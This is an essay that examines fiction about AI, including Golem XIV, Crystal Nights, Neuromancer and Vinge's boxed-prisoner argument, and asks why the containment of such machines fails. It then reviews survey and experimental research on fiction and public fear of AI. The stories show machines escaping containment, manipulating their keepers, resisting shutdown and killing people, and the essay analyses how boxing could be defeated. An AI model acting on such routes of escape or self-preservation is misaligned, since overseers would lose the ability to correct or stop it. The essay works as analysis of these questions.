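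Golem's motives are mixed. It conceals its growth from people who have already dismantled a predecessor, which looks like self-protection, but Popp insists that the Hussites' plot didn't cause its departure. He thinks Golem saw humanity as an insoluble problem and saw no use in helping people who resist help. Golem also had somewhere else to go, which may have mattered at least as much as its view of humanity.

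Contact can also end without any motive. In Dan Simmons's *Ilium*, robots on the moons of Jupiter lost touch with people more than two thousand years ago and developed their own civilisation.

### Whether indifference is safe

Indifference appeals to those left behind because a machine that doesn't care about people has no wish to rule or punish them. Creve argues in the foreword that humanity is in no danger of being taken over by machines like Golem, because Golem has no interest in power. Popp adds that Golem considered violence senseless rather than immoral. Forcing people into an ideal order would have seemed to it like using force to solve a geometry problem.

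Wojewoda broadly agrees, and thinks people have more reason to fear what other people will do with AI. But he also observes that AI can become part of the pressure organisations put on their workers, even if it has no desires of its own.

The safety argument is stronger if the machine can go into space. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* includes a passage in which J. D. Bernal calculates that the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy. A machine that needed a lot of power would do far better to leave than to fight people for their power stations. It would also escape the weather and the people around it.

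Machines that don't care about people may still want things that people need. Aldiss's machines, for example, take Manhattan without ever setting out to be cruel. Palm summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fear that a superintelligence with an advantage over humanity and different values might, even without disliking people, see them as a threat or as a material resource.

Moving into space may not solve this either. Suppose the departed machines surround the Sun with an even cloud of collectors that catches a tenth of its light. The Earth would then get a tenth less sunlight, even though the machines were millions of miles away and had no interest in it. A simple heat-balance calculation gives a temperature drop of about seven degrees Celsius, comparable to an ice age. The machines could avoid this by leaving a gap for the Earth, with almost no loss to themselves, but only if they thought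 of it and cared enough to do it.

Lem's Golem describes minds that keep growing until they need energies found only in stars. One of them becomes an object smaller than the Moon in which electrons sink into protons, as in a neutron star. A real neutron star usually has more mass than the Sun, so one that formed nearby would wreck the planets' orbits. Golem presents this as the path of an advanced intelligence, and it is hard to see how anyone could live near it. If Popp is right that the two machines had to leave Earth before developing further, that is good for people.

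Even an indifferent machine may respond when people bother it. Before Golem leaves, the Hussites try several times to send a truck full of dynamite into the car park under its building. First the truck's brakes jam. On another attempt the radio that steers the truck fails, and on the next, two of the conspirators fall ill with meningitis. A gas tank explodes and burns the people sent to replace them. Finally the dynamite goes off during loading, some seventy miles from MIT, and kills four people. The physicist among the conspirators notices that the accidents are getting worse and happening farther away.

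Popp is sure that Annie, whose thoughts can act directly on matter, was responsible. Golem would have been subtler. He compares her to a man at work who waves away a few flies and swats them when they come back, without wondering why they keep landing on his papers. The Hussites then plan to hide an atomic bomb in a large city and demand that the government destroy both machines. Popp doesn't know what Annie would have done if the government had given in, but he thinks it might have ended in catastrophe.

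One could defend Annie because people were trying to kill her, she escalated gradually, and nobody died until the fifth attempt. Many governments would have escalated faster. But the comparison with flies suggests a danger that an angry machine might not pose. An enemy usually distinguishes its attackers from everyone else, if only because it wants to win, whereas a man swatting flies doesn't try to find out which one landed on the page. Millions of people who had never heard of the Hussites might have suffered for what a small group had done.

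An indifferent machine could also have a lasting reason to interfere. The people who built it can build another, which might compete with it for energy or try to destroy it. This would matter little to a machine that had gone far enough away. One that stayed on Earth might stop human laboratories from building another machine and ignore everything else people did.

Indifferent machines are safest when they are far away, have plenty of what they need and aren't worried about rivals. Annie makes her own energy, but while she remains on Earth, she isn't certain to meet any of these conditions. She won't tell the people around her where her tolerance ends, so they can find out only by provoking her.

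## Why containment fails in these stories

The builders in *Golem XIV* relied on obedience and had no way to hold a machine that lost interest in obeying. The maker in *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008) has far more control. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, keeps artificial creatures in a simulated world called Sapphire. He can change its weather, biology and speed, and delete anything in it, but the creatures still escape and take the computer with them.

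Cliff owns a processor that nobody else has, a crystal that computes with light and costs about half a billion dollars. He wants to evolve a conscious mind on it, because nobody knows how to design one. Julie Dehghani, the AI researcher he most wants to hire, turns him down. She says evolution works through failure and death, so he would be inflicting suffering on purpose. Cliff answers that someone with worse intentions will do it if he doesn't, and that whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable. He also promises that the creatures will be grateful to him, since he can breed them for gratitude. Dehghani suspects that he can't have minds that are both superior and submissive.

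### What Cliff can do, and stops doing

The Phites are crab-like creatures whose bodies consist of small beads that they can see and rearrange. Two parents make an infant by pooling their spare beads and sculpting them, partly by copying each other's bodies. A Phite can also learn a rival's anatomy by opening the rival up. In one scene, five blue Phites hold a pink one down, study how it breathes in thin air and let it go. Cliff and his chief engineer, Lucien Crace, gave the Phites the ability to study and rearrange bodies so that they would become inventive long before they had language.

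Cliff wants to keep both the blues and the pinks, so Lucien deletes the other ten million Phites on the planet and leaves a few thousand. Cliff feels no guilt, because the deaths are painless. He can also rewind history when a decision goes badly, and he stores enough information to bring lost species back. When the Phites are slow to develop language, he sends famines, and hundreds of millions of tribes starve before one learns to talk.

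The famines work, but Cliff then gives up his power to erase. Looking through a list of what the Phites talk about, he finds a single entry under G, "Grief", and immediately decides that they must stop dying. Lucien asks how the team will control creatures it can no longer select. The question is fair, because Cliff has stopped breeding the Phites before breeding any gratitude into them. Egan also doesn't show him rewinding history again. Cliff now thinks the Phites are as conscious as he is, and rewinding would undo their lives.

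The Phites never die and would soon fill their computer, so Cliff reduces their fertility to zero. He intends this to give them a reason to leave. They can have children again only if they learn the physics of his world and build roomier hardware there. Meanwhile, couples go on sculpting infants that never come alive, and some Phites kill themselves.

Cliff now relies on the Thought Police to keep the Phites loyal. This program, which has a crystal to itself, spreads the ideas he likes and stops others from catching on. It spreads the idea that Phites should improve their own brains, which they do with the same skill they once used to make infants. The improved Phites then adopt a dense new language that Cliff's software can't translate. He has a record of every change to their brains, but they found the improvements by making thousands of small changes and feeling the results, and they wrote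 very little down. Cliff freezes Sapphire for six months while a dozen new linguists work on the problem, but they make no progress.

The freeze is the only barrier in the story that never fails, since nothing can escape from a world where no time passes. Cliff ends it because competitors are close to building comparable machines and frozen Phites do no work. He has the Thought Police persuade about a quarter of the Phites to stay unimproved, so that the others must explain themselves in the old language. From then on, he understands only what the Phites choose to translate.

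Cliff also recruits an informant. Primo, an improved Phite, has just built a computer and joked that a powerful enough one might contain a world. Cliff visits him in the body of a Phite and proves who he is by starting and stopping the rain. Primo asks why he didn't stop time in Sapphire until a bigger computer was ready. Cliff says he needs the Phites to build it, because a war is coming among his own people. Then he asks how Primo can refuse someone who gave him life. Egan ends the scene before Primo replies, and Cliff goes ahead as if Primo had agreed.

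### The way out

Cliff leaves a black monolith on Sapphire's moon for the Phites to find. It controls the Play Pen, a vacuum chamber in the basement of his San Francisco tower, where they can move real atoms with fifty thousand microscopic tips. At full speed the Phites think millions of times faster than people, so even a short delay would hold them up. Cliff therefore keeps the crystals a few centimetres from the chamber, and he forbids Lucien to slow Sapphire down.

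By the time Cliff starts paying attention, the Phites have worked out how atoms bond and made thousands of small molecules. As he watches, they build memory elements and logic gates. By early afternoon they are probing the inside of the proton, and by late evening they know about as much particle physics as humanity does. If they think exactly a million times faster than people, twelve hours in the basement gives them nearly fourteen centuries. They also have about a thousand times as many atomic physicists as Lucien, who has six. Primo reports that the work will somehow help with the fertility problem, and Cliff is proud of the Phites.

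That night he is taking the lift down to the Play Pen when Lucien tells him to get to the helicopter. He hesitates, and wakes in hospital with burns over 60 per cent of his body. His physicists tentatively conclude that the Phites created a small universe, pulled the crystals and the Play Pen into it, and left behind an opening that shrank and fell through the Earth. The Thought Police were guarding the data link to the moon and would have stopped any Phite who tried to copy itself out through it, but the Phites moved the whole computer instead. They may not have survived, because the new universe might contain nothing to power the crystals.

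The Phites escape through a miracle of physics, much like the miracle that saves Čapek's robots, but they need it only for the last step. Cliff has already given them a reason to leave, a language he can't read and tools that work in his world. He could have kept them contained indefinitely by leaving out the monolith. But he wanted them to make him immortal and win his war, and they couldn't do either while sealed off from his world.

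Reviewers have mostly asked whether Cliff had any right to keep the Phites. Letson (2019), in *Russell Letson Reviews The Best of Greg Egan by Greg Egan*, says the story turns on the morality of playing god with sentient beings, and Publishers Weekly's *Crystal Nights and Other Stories* calls it a critique of technologists who like the idea of enslaved creations. Readers also argued about the story in the comments on *BSFA nominee*, a post by Vector, the British Science Fiction Association's critical magazine. One called the escape "an entirely human act" that anyone would attempt. Another replied that nobody knows the psychology of the improved Phites, because people have only what the Phites chose to say in the old language. The reply is more careful, since the Phites may have been running away from Cliff or looking for somewhere to have children, as he had told them to.

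Cliff decides that Primo betrayed him. Lucien comes to the hospital to resign, and says the war was a fantasy he went along with because the pay was good. He adds that the Phites were only forty or fifty years ahead of human physics, and that a private universe may one day cost about as much as a private island. After Lucien leaves, Cliff thinks happily about having a universe of his own and the workers he will need in it.

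### A crueller jailer

The closest earlier story is Theodore Sturgeon's *Microcosmic God*, published in *Astounding Science-Fiction* in 1941. The reviewer at *Vector* evidently expected people to compare the two stories, but admitted to not having read Sturgeon's. In it, James Kidder, a biochemist who lives alone on an island, wants to learn faster than the human race can teach him, so he breeds a quicker race, the Neoterics. They are about three inches long and live for about fifteen days, with a new generation every eight. They catch up with human civilisation in two hundred days, or twenty-five generations.

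Kidder makes them inventive by putting them in danger. In one experiment he lowers a huge plunger towards them at four inches a day and leaves them little except aluminium oxide and electric power. They save themselves by inventing an aluminium alloy stronger than steel, and Kidder takes one of the pillars they built from it to analyse.

Kidder keeps the Neoterics in a sealed building with an atmosphere rich in ammonia, and ordinary air would kill them. He demonstrates this to every fourth generation, once every thirty-two days, so many Neoterics live and die without seeing it and have to take their ancestors' word for it. He gives his orders by teletype, and if anyone uses materials for an unauthorised purpose, he kills half the tribe. The Neoterics respond with a legal code under which the tribe executes the offender before Kidder can punish everyone.

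None of these barriers fails during the story, and the Neoterics never leave their sealed rooms. The danger comes from their inventions, which do get out. Kidder's banker, Conant, has grown rich by selling them without knowing that the Neoterics exist. He persuades Kidder to produce a new source of power, takes the working model at gunpoint and builds a full-sized plant on the island. With weapons that run on its power, he forces the President to take his orders. Then he sends nine planes to bomb the island, apart from the plant.

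As the planes approach, Kidder types a request for an impenetrable shield. The Neoterics raise one around themselves, but it also blocks his teletype, so for the first time in their history nobody can give them orders. They lower the shield to ask for instructions and beg forgiveness for acting without permission. Kidder has them extend it over the whole island, which cuts off the plant's power and ruins Conant.

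Amazing Stories' *Retro Read* describes the story as a parable of hubris. It quotes the opening line, which is about two men rather than the Neoterics: "a man who had too much power, and a man who took too much". The narrator begins to worry about the Neoterics only at the end. Years later, naval guns still can't dent their shield, Kidder may be dead, and the narrator fears the day when the Neoterics take the shield down and come out.

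He has no evidence that the Neoterics want to come out. But Kidder's rule depends on one man and a teletype, and their code forbids other uses of materials and power "unless no command appears". Once Kidder dies, they can build whatever they like without breaking their code.

Cliff loses his captives partly because, halfway through the story, he develops a conscience about creatures he has already wronged. Kidder never develops one, and his captives apologise to him, which makes the comparison uncomfortable. But Kidder also never teaches his captives about his world or asks them to work in it. If he had given them a Play Pen, he might have lost them just as quickly, however frightened they were.

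### Police, an archive and an off switch

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the barrier is the law. An international agency, the Turing police, licenses AIs and will wipe any that tries to make itself smarter, which is the first step in stories of this kind. Wintermute, an AI owned by the Tessier-Ashpool family's company, wants to merge with another of the family's AIs. To do this, it needs someone to speak a password at a terminal in the family's home, and its makers have ensured that it cannot know the word.

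Wintermute uses people to get around its restrictions. It has surgeons repair the damaged nerves of a hacker named Case and leave sacs of poison in his blood vessels that will undo the repair if he doesn't finish the job. When the Turing police arrest Case, Wintermute takes control of nearby machinery and kills the officers.

The police are competent, but they enforce a rule that Marie-France Tessier, who had the AIs built, never accepted. She hoped the family and its machines would live as one, and she seems to have given Wintermute its need to merge. Her daughter finally speaks the password. An agency that licenses machines can do little about an owner who secretly wants the machine to break the rules. The merged AI does not want to rule anyone. It tells Case that it has found another of its kind near Alpha Centauri.

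In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a hostile superintelligence, later called the Blight, has lain dormant in a forgotten archive for billions of years. Human researchers find the archive and hope it will make their civilisation rich. They work in a remote laboratory and keep its network separate from all others. But they cannot use the archive without running what is in it, so they follow its recipes, adding new machines to the network as required. By the time they realise what they have built, it far surpasses them, and a handful of them try to escape by ship.

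The minds in the archive were contained because nobody was reading it, though the researchers think of their isolated network as the barrier. While they lay dormant, these minds only had to look valuable and did not need to outwit anyone.

James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) has the most sensible characters of any of these books. It begins on the Moon, where a computer is ordered to clear a ridge quickly. Its orders don't rule out bombarding the ridge with rock from a cargo launcher, so it does, and nearly kills the surveyors working there. Before anyone puts a more capable system in charge of the Earth's networks, researchers decide to test whether people could still turn such a system off. They install one, called Spartacus, on a space station, give it a survival instinct and start cutting its power. If all else fails, the authorities can destroy the station.

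Spartacus defends its power supply, then builds drones and fights, and people die. The test is a little unfair because the researchers gave Spartacus the instinct that makes it resist, so they can't learn whether a machine without that instinct would develop one. But while the machine is still on a station they are prepared to lose, they find out that the off switch doesn't work. The danger passes because Spartacus works out that the creatures aboard are thinking beings who also want to survive, and it stops fighting, which nobody could have counted on.

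### A prisoner a million times faster

A year after *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge argued in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine their results. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in their own house, able to exchange only limited data with masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could produce "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

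| Time for the masters | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,500 years |

The difference in speed gives the prisoner far more time to plan, but it also hurts the prisoner. The prisoner can spend five years on a plan while the masters spend two and a half minutes making tea. But if they take a minute to read each message and reply, the prisoner waits almost two years for every answer and gets only two or three in five years, too few for most people to talk their way out of prison. If the prisoner advises the masters to build something, they may need months to do it, and the prisoner will have to wait hundreds of thousands of years.

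A few years of the AI's own time, as Vinge suggests, is therefore much too short, but his argument works better over a longer period. He thinks such a fast mind would probably burn out after a few weeks of outside time. At one exchange a minute, three weeks allows about 30,000 exchanges, and the AI would have almost two years of its own time to prepare each message. That might well be enough for it to escape, provided its masters keep talking to it.

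In *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of the essay, Vinge (1993) leaves out the helpful advice and says only that the prisoner would find a way to escape. The earlier wording is better because it explains how thinking inside the house can change anything outside it. The masters act on what they hear, as Conant does with the Neoterics' power source and the researchers do with the archive's recipes.

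The argument makes three assumptions. The prisoner has to want to leave, and the Neoterics, at least, don't. There must also be a way out that the prisoner could find by thinking, because thought can't create one where none exists. And the prisoner has to know enough about the world outside. The Phites had centuries to think in Sapphire, but they learned nothing about real physics until Cliff gave them an instrument for studying it.

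Vinge partly concedes the point about thinking time. He says that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, might never arrive at a human insight. He calls a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity" and one that is better in kind "strong superhumanity". The prisoner in the house has only speed, so the example is persuasive mainly about barriers that a clever person could get past with enough time. A strongly superhuman prisoner might do much better, but Vinge himself finds it hard to say what such a mind would be like.

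The argument also assumes that the masters don't slow or pause the prisoner. If they can run it at human speed, or stop it for a month while they think about its last message, its advantage disappears. Cliff has this power and uses it more than once. The masters might also have fast machines to check the prisoner's advice, though they would then have to trust those machines.

Vinge's explanation of why the masters wouldn't slow the prisoner down comes from his discussion of a different barrier, rules built into the machine's mind. Isaac Asimov's robots have such rules, which forbid them to harm people. Vinge argues that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. He says much the same about laws against building such machines, which would merely ensure that somebody else got them first. Lem's Professor Patch,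 discussing his "axiological threshold", argues instead that the machine would come to question its rules.

Running the prisoner slowly or ignoring its advice also puts its masters at a disadvantage against their rivals. This makes competition the more important half of the case, and "intrinsically" the wrong word, because masters with no rivals could run the prisoner slowly and distrust its advice for as long as they liked.

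Twelve years later, Vinge (2005) called his singularity scenario "a little extreme" in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, though he still thought it was the most likely of the futures that aren't disasters.

### Why so few barriers hold

A story about a machine that stays where its makers put it is hard to write, because there is no chase, nobody learns a lesson, and little changes between the first chapter and the last. Writers therefore have a strong reason to let containment fail, whether or not they think it would fail in real life.

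This bias can be very large. Suppose that people build a hundred barriers around dangerous machines and ninety-five hold. If novelists write about four out of five failures but only one in fifty successes, they produce four stories of failure and about two of success. Two-thirds of the stories then show a failure, even though only a twentieth of the barriers failed. The example makes fiction look more informative than it is, because it gives novelists real cases to choose from. Egan and Gibson had none, so a reader can't work back from their stories to a true failure rate by correcting for the bias.

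Some fictional barriers work, often as background to the story. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), humanity destroyed its thinking machines thousands of years ago, and a religious ban still prevents anyone from building more. Herbert uses the ban to keep thinking machines out of the story so that he can write about dynasties, deserts and people trained to calculate like computers. The ban in Butler's *Erewhon* also holds. In his essay, Vinge mentions such fictional bans and argues that real ones would fail.

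When the plot involves a barrier that holds, the barrier usually comes close to failing first. In Isaac Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers have weakened a robot's built-in duty to protect people, because ordinary robots kept pulling them out of mildly dangerous experiments. An irritated man tells the robot to get lost. It obeys by hiding among sixty-two identical-looking robots, and the psychologist Susan Calvin has to trick it into giving itself away.

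Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) has a simpler solution. Joe is a home computer with a manufacturing fault that makes it eager to help. It tells anyone who asks over the network how to rob a bank or poison a spouse. A repairman works out which machine is responsible, disconnects it and puts it in his cellar. Containment works because Joe has no wish to defend itself. But the repairman hasn't destroyed Joe and sometimes thinks about what else he could ask it.

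Even *A Fire Upon the Deep* has a barrier that works. In Vinge's galaxy, the laws of nature allow superhuman minds only in the outer regions, and clever machines become stupid nearer the centre. At the end of the novel, an ancient countermeasure stops the Blight by pushing the slow region outwards over it, but this also strands or kills an enormous number of people who had nothing to do with the archive.

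Counting the stories doesn't help estimate how often containment would fail. They are more useful for understanding how it might fail, because readers can judge whether a cause is plausible without knowing how common it is. Superior intelligence isn't needed to explain Conant's greed, since the Neoterics could have been rather dull as long as their inventions made money. Nor is it needed to explain the researchers' decision to open the archive, although it is needed to explain what happens to them afterwards.

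Misplaced trust is just as ordinary, and organisations make the same mistake with human informants. Cliff relies on an informant whose loyalty he has never tested and whose reports he can't check because he doesn't understand the language they come from.

Rivalry may be the most convincing cause, since it gives people a reason to drop precautions that they know are working. The rivals Cliff watches may not even be competing with him. They are selling a search engine, making talking portraits of the dead and teaching robots to play with blocks. Some are evidently close to matching his crystal, but he seems to have mostly imagined the war he expects them to fight. Still, his fear of them is enough to make him restart Sapphire before anyone can read the new language.

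Some readers doubt that Cliff is plausible. In the roundup at Vector, the reviewer Karen Burnham isn't sure that anyone so unstable would be running a billion-dollar software company. A commenter thinks Cliff is so peculiar that readers can dismiss him as a lone madman, along with the larger questions. The commenter adds that Cliff starts from a position that sounds reasonable and realizes it is unreasonable only after he has done terrible harm.

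In Egan's story, Cliff stops killing the Phites because he thinks they are people, stops their births because he has run out of room, and unfreezes their world because he is afraid of being overtaken. A saner man might have made any of these decisions. The Phites also don't have to talk him into giving them a way out. On the night he discovered that they could talk, before they had learned to write, he decided that they would have to build hardware in his world.

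## What surveys and experiments show about fiction and public fear

Novelists have good reasons to let containment fail, whether or not it would fail in a real laboratory. People who know AI mainly from novels and films might therefore expect real machines to escape. Commentators often blame fiction for public fear of AI. This complaint combines three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that people know AI from fiction, which a survey can test by asking a representative sample where they learned about AI. A stronger claim is that people who read or watch a lot of this fiction fear AI more than others do, which researchers can test only by measuring both the habit and the fear in the same people. The strongest claim is that fiction causes the fear. Testing it requires an experiment that randomly assigns people a frightening story or something else, so that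 the groups don't differ systematically beforehand.

### Where people hear about AI

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that Google researchers and the polling firm Ipsos ran in July 2019 with 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. When asked how they had learned about AI, 40 per cent named films or TV shows, compared with 45 per cent for social media and 42 per cent for TV reports and commentaries. Only 13 per cent mentioned using AI products themselves.

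Fiction is a common source, but people could name several, so the 40 per cent figure doesn't show how many rely mainly on films. It also depends on memory, and people often remember an idea after forgetting where they came across it. Someone who saw a robot film at twelve may think an idea from it came from last week's news. The true share could therefore be higher or lower.

One American respondent asked whether nobody watches films or reads science fiction, because "It ALWAYS ends badly". This person treats fictional plots as if they were a record of real events, which critics call fictional evidence.

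The survey also asked what feelings AI brought to mind. Worried answers came from 33 per cent of Canadians, 31 per cent of Australians and French people and 30 per cent of Americans, but from 14 per cent of South Koreans, 11 per cent of Nigerians and 9 per cent of Indians. These national figures can't show whether the people who named films were the ones who worried. The Indian figure may also be too low, since people on survey panels there are known for giving answers they think will please.

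People will mention fiction more often when a survey includes it in a list of sources than when they have to bring it up themselves. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people in Britain how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 (about 2 per cent) mentioned fiction. Six of those 14 named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. The people who mentioned robots may well have got the idea from films, but they could also have got it from news about factories.

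### Loss of control in the newspaper

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three online workers to label each paragraph for optimism and for particular hopes and fears. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Coverage stayed optimistic overall, with two to three hopeful articles for every pessimistic one.

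The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so the 1980s baseline may depend on a handful of articles. Fast and Horvitz also counted a paragraph even if only one of the three workers saw the fear in it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were wrongly included.

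The definition of loss of control used in the measurement included fictional examples, "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". Skynet is the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and *Ex Machina* (2014) is about a robot that tricks its way out of a locked house. These examples helped the workers recognise the fear, but they don't show that the journalists got it from films.

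The timing doesn't support the idea that films were the main cause either. The newspaper's subject keywords linked AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, well before the fear became common, although discussion of AI in fiction grew over the whole period. Coverage of AI rose sharply in late 2009, after advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting where AI researchers discussed the long-term dangers of their work. By 2015 the paper was reporting the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, so readers had begun to hear warnings about AI from scientists and businessmen as well as from films.

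A newspaper's coverage may also differ from public opinion. To check whether the trend held elsewhere, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on posts about AI from the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015. Fear of losing control rose there too, which makes it less likely that the trend was peculiar to one newspaper. But Reddit users also read the news, so this result can't separate the effect of news from the effect of fiction.

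### Four hopes and their fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) grouped English-language stories about AI by four hopes, each paired with a fear that grows out of it. For example, people want machines to do their work and then fear that nobody will need human workers, or want powerful weapons and then fear that the weapons will turn on them. Cave and Dihal argue that the hopes are unstable, because whatever would fulfil each hope also makes the paired fear possible.

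*Scary Robots* tested all eight ideas on the British public. The survey drew 1,078 respondents from a market-research panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Those who had heard of AI read one sentence for each idea and said whether they had come across it in the media or in conversation, whether it excited or concerned them, and whether they thought it was likely to come true. The table gives percentages and leaves out answers in the middle of each scale.

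| Idea | What AI might do | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | let people live forever | 19 | 25 | 21 | 19 | 28 |
| Inhumanity | make people more machine than human | 13 | 8 | 38 | 12 | 30 |
| Ease | do more everyday tasks | 53 | 29 | 13 | 48 | 5 |
| Obsolescence | replace the need for people | 55 | 8 | 51 | 35 | 12 |
| Gratification | become the perfect friend | 16 | 11 | 30 | 18 | 26 |
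| Alienation | make people prefer AI to each other | 20 | 8 | 51 | 18 | 25 |
| Dominance | provide smarter weapons | 30 | 17 | 34 | 42 | 7 |
| Uprising | become more powerful than people | 44 | 7 | 45 | 30 | 16 |

Uprising was well known and widely feared, and nearly twice as many people thought it likely as thought it unlikely. But more people were concerned about obsolescence and alienation. The obsolescence result is hard to interpret because the sentence describing it mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, which overlapped with alienation.

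The only description of uprising was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". That fits both Colossus, which rules people, and Golem XIV, which loses interest in them. A person who found the description alarming might have been thinking of a revolt, a takeover, an AI that leaves, or a computer that is better than people at a single task such as chess.

Cave and Dihal's scheme has no obvious place for machines that leave. Samantha in *Her* at first fulfils the hope of gratification, which the scheme pairs with the fear that people will prefer machines to one another. Theodore comes close to that, but he is heartbroken because Samantha has found something she prefers to him.

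### Why fans might be more afraid anyway

None of these surveys compares the fears of people who consume a lot of science fiction with those of people who don't. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter made that comparison in a 2018 study. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. They also asked what they thought of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to the researchers' summary for Good Authority, a political science site, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons.

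We can't tell from that result whether the films made them oppose the weapons, because people choose their own films. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 are afraid of AI, and that films have no effect on anyone. Half of the fearful people watch a lot of robot films, perhaps because the subject interests them, but only a quarter of the other 800 do. The heavy viewers are then 100 fearful people and 200 others, so a third of them are afraid. Among the 700 light viewers, 100 people are afraid, or one in seven. Heavy viewers are more than twice as likely to fear AI, even though the films caused none of that fear.

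Self-selection could also hide a real effect. Many science fiction fans like technology, and if they start out less worried than other people, a film that frightens them may only raise their worry to the average. People who haven't seen these films are also hard to find. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

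Memory can also create a link between films and fear. Someone who has just answered questions about killer robots may remember more films about them, and someone who fears robots may remember such films more vividly. Young and Carpenter asked half the sample the film questions first and the other half last, so they could at least check whether the order mattered.

People also learn about AI from the news and from using it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier studies. One found more negative coverage in newspaper headlines after the release of ChatGPT. Another found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, while others linked familiarity with greater trust. Personal use could therefore push opinion either way, and heavy viewers of science fiction may differ from other people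 in how much they use AI and read news about it.

### Reminding people of killer robots

Young and Carpenter's study was also an experiment, because they varied the order of the questions and the name of the weapons. Some respondents read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons, but the name made no significant difference to their attitudes. Carpenter had found the same in an earlier survey, where people supported a ban just as much when she called the movement behind it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

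Reminding people of science fiction by asking about films before asking for their views on the weapons also made no significant difference across the whole sample. It did strengthen opposition among those who had seen the most science fiction. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, but their summary gives no figures.

Both results are less certain than they sound. With 500 people in each half of the sample and opinion evenly divided, chance alone can easily produce a difference of six percentage points in either direction, so a reminder that moved opinion by three points could go unnoticed. The fans are a much smaller group. If they were a tenth of the sample, there would be about 50 in each half, and chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 points. An effect has to look very large to stand out in a group that small, so the effects researchers do find there tend to be overestimates.

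The experiment also tests the effect of reminding people of the films, not of watching them. Someone who saw *The Terminator* in 1984 has had decades to absorb its influence, and a list of titles in a questionnaire may add nothing. The null result is good evidence that campaigners can't frighten the public just by saying "killer robots", but much weaker evidence that forty years of films about them have had no effect.

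Carpenter had already argued with another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, about how to measure these attitudes. Horowitz had shown that support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, that his scenarios all favoured the weapons. If she had given people scenarios in which the weapons turned on their masters, she wrote, he would have been the first to complain. Horowitz replied on the same blog that he wanted to know how political arguments would change opinion, rather than to measure opinion in isolation.

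Both methods are legitimate. Carpenter's neutral wording is better for finding out what people think now, and Horowitz's scenarios for finding out what might change their minds. A study of frightening fiction would need the scenario Carpenter offered as an obviously unfair example, in which weapons turn on their masters, and a second group that read something else.

### Showing people a whole story

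In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch an entire film, either *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about journalists and a man who says he is building a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what humanlike robots are. Students with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one. The pattern held two weeks later.

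However, only the choice of film was random. The researchers didn't assign anyone a sense of connection to robots, so the later links in the chain are correlations and may not be causal. The groups were also small, at 29 and 27 people. A simple comparison of groups that size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would be a large effect for one film.

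The study is still relevant because its robot is friendly. If the result holds, fiction about robots can make people more willing to have one, so a survey that only counts science fiction films may be combining opposite effects that cancel out. Appel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than did people who read an information leaflet about it.

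In an experiment by David Rapp and colleagues, readers used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than they used information from a story with an ordinary setting. Readers may therefore be less likely to apply what they read about a spaceship's computer to the one on their desk. If so, a near-future thriller about AI agents might influence them more than a novel about machines on Titan.

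Fiction can change political attitudes, though not always as expected. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with dystopian fiction. The fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, it didn't make them trust politics less or feel less able to influence it. These experiments weren't about AI, but they show that a story can change one attitude without changing a related one. A novel about escaped machines might, for example, make readers more willing to support a ban without making them more afraid.

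### The missing test

None of these studies separates stories about AI leaving its makers from the more familiar robot revolt, and most don't even distinguish a machine that people can't control from one that wants to harm them. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, say that relatively little is known about whether stories about AI in general influence what different publics think.

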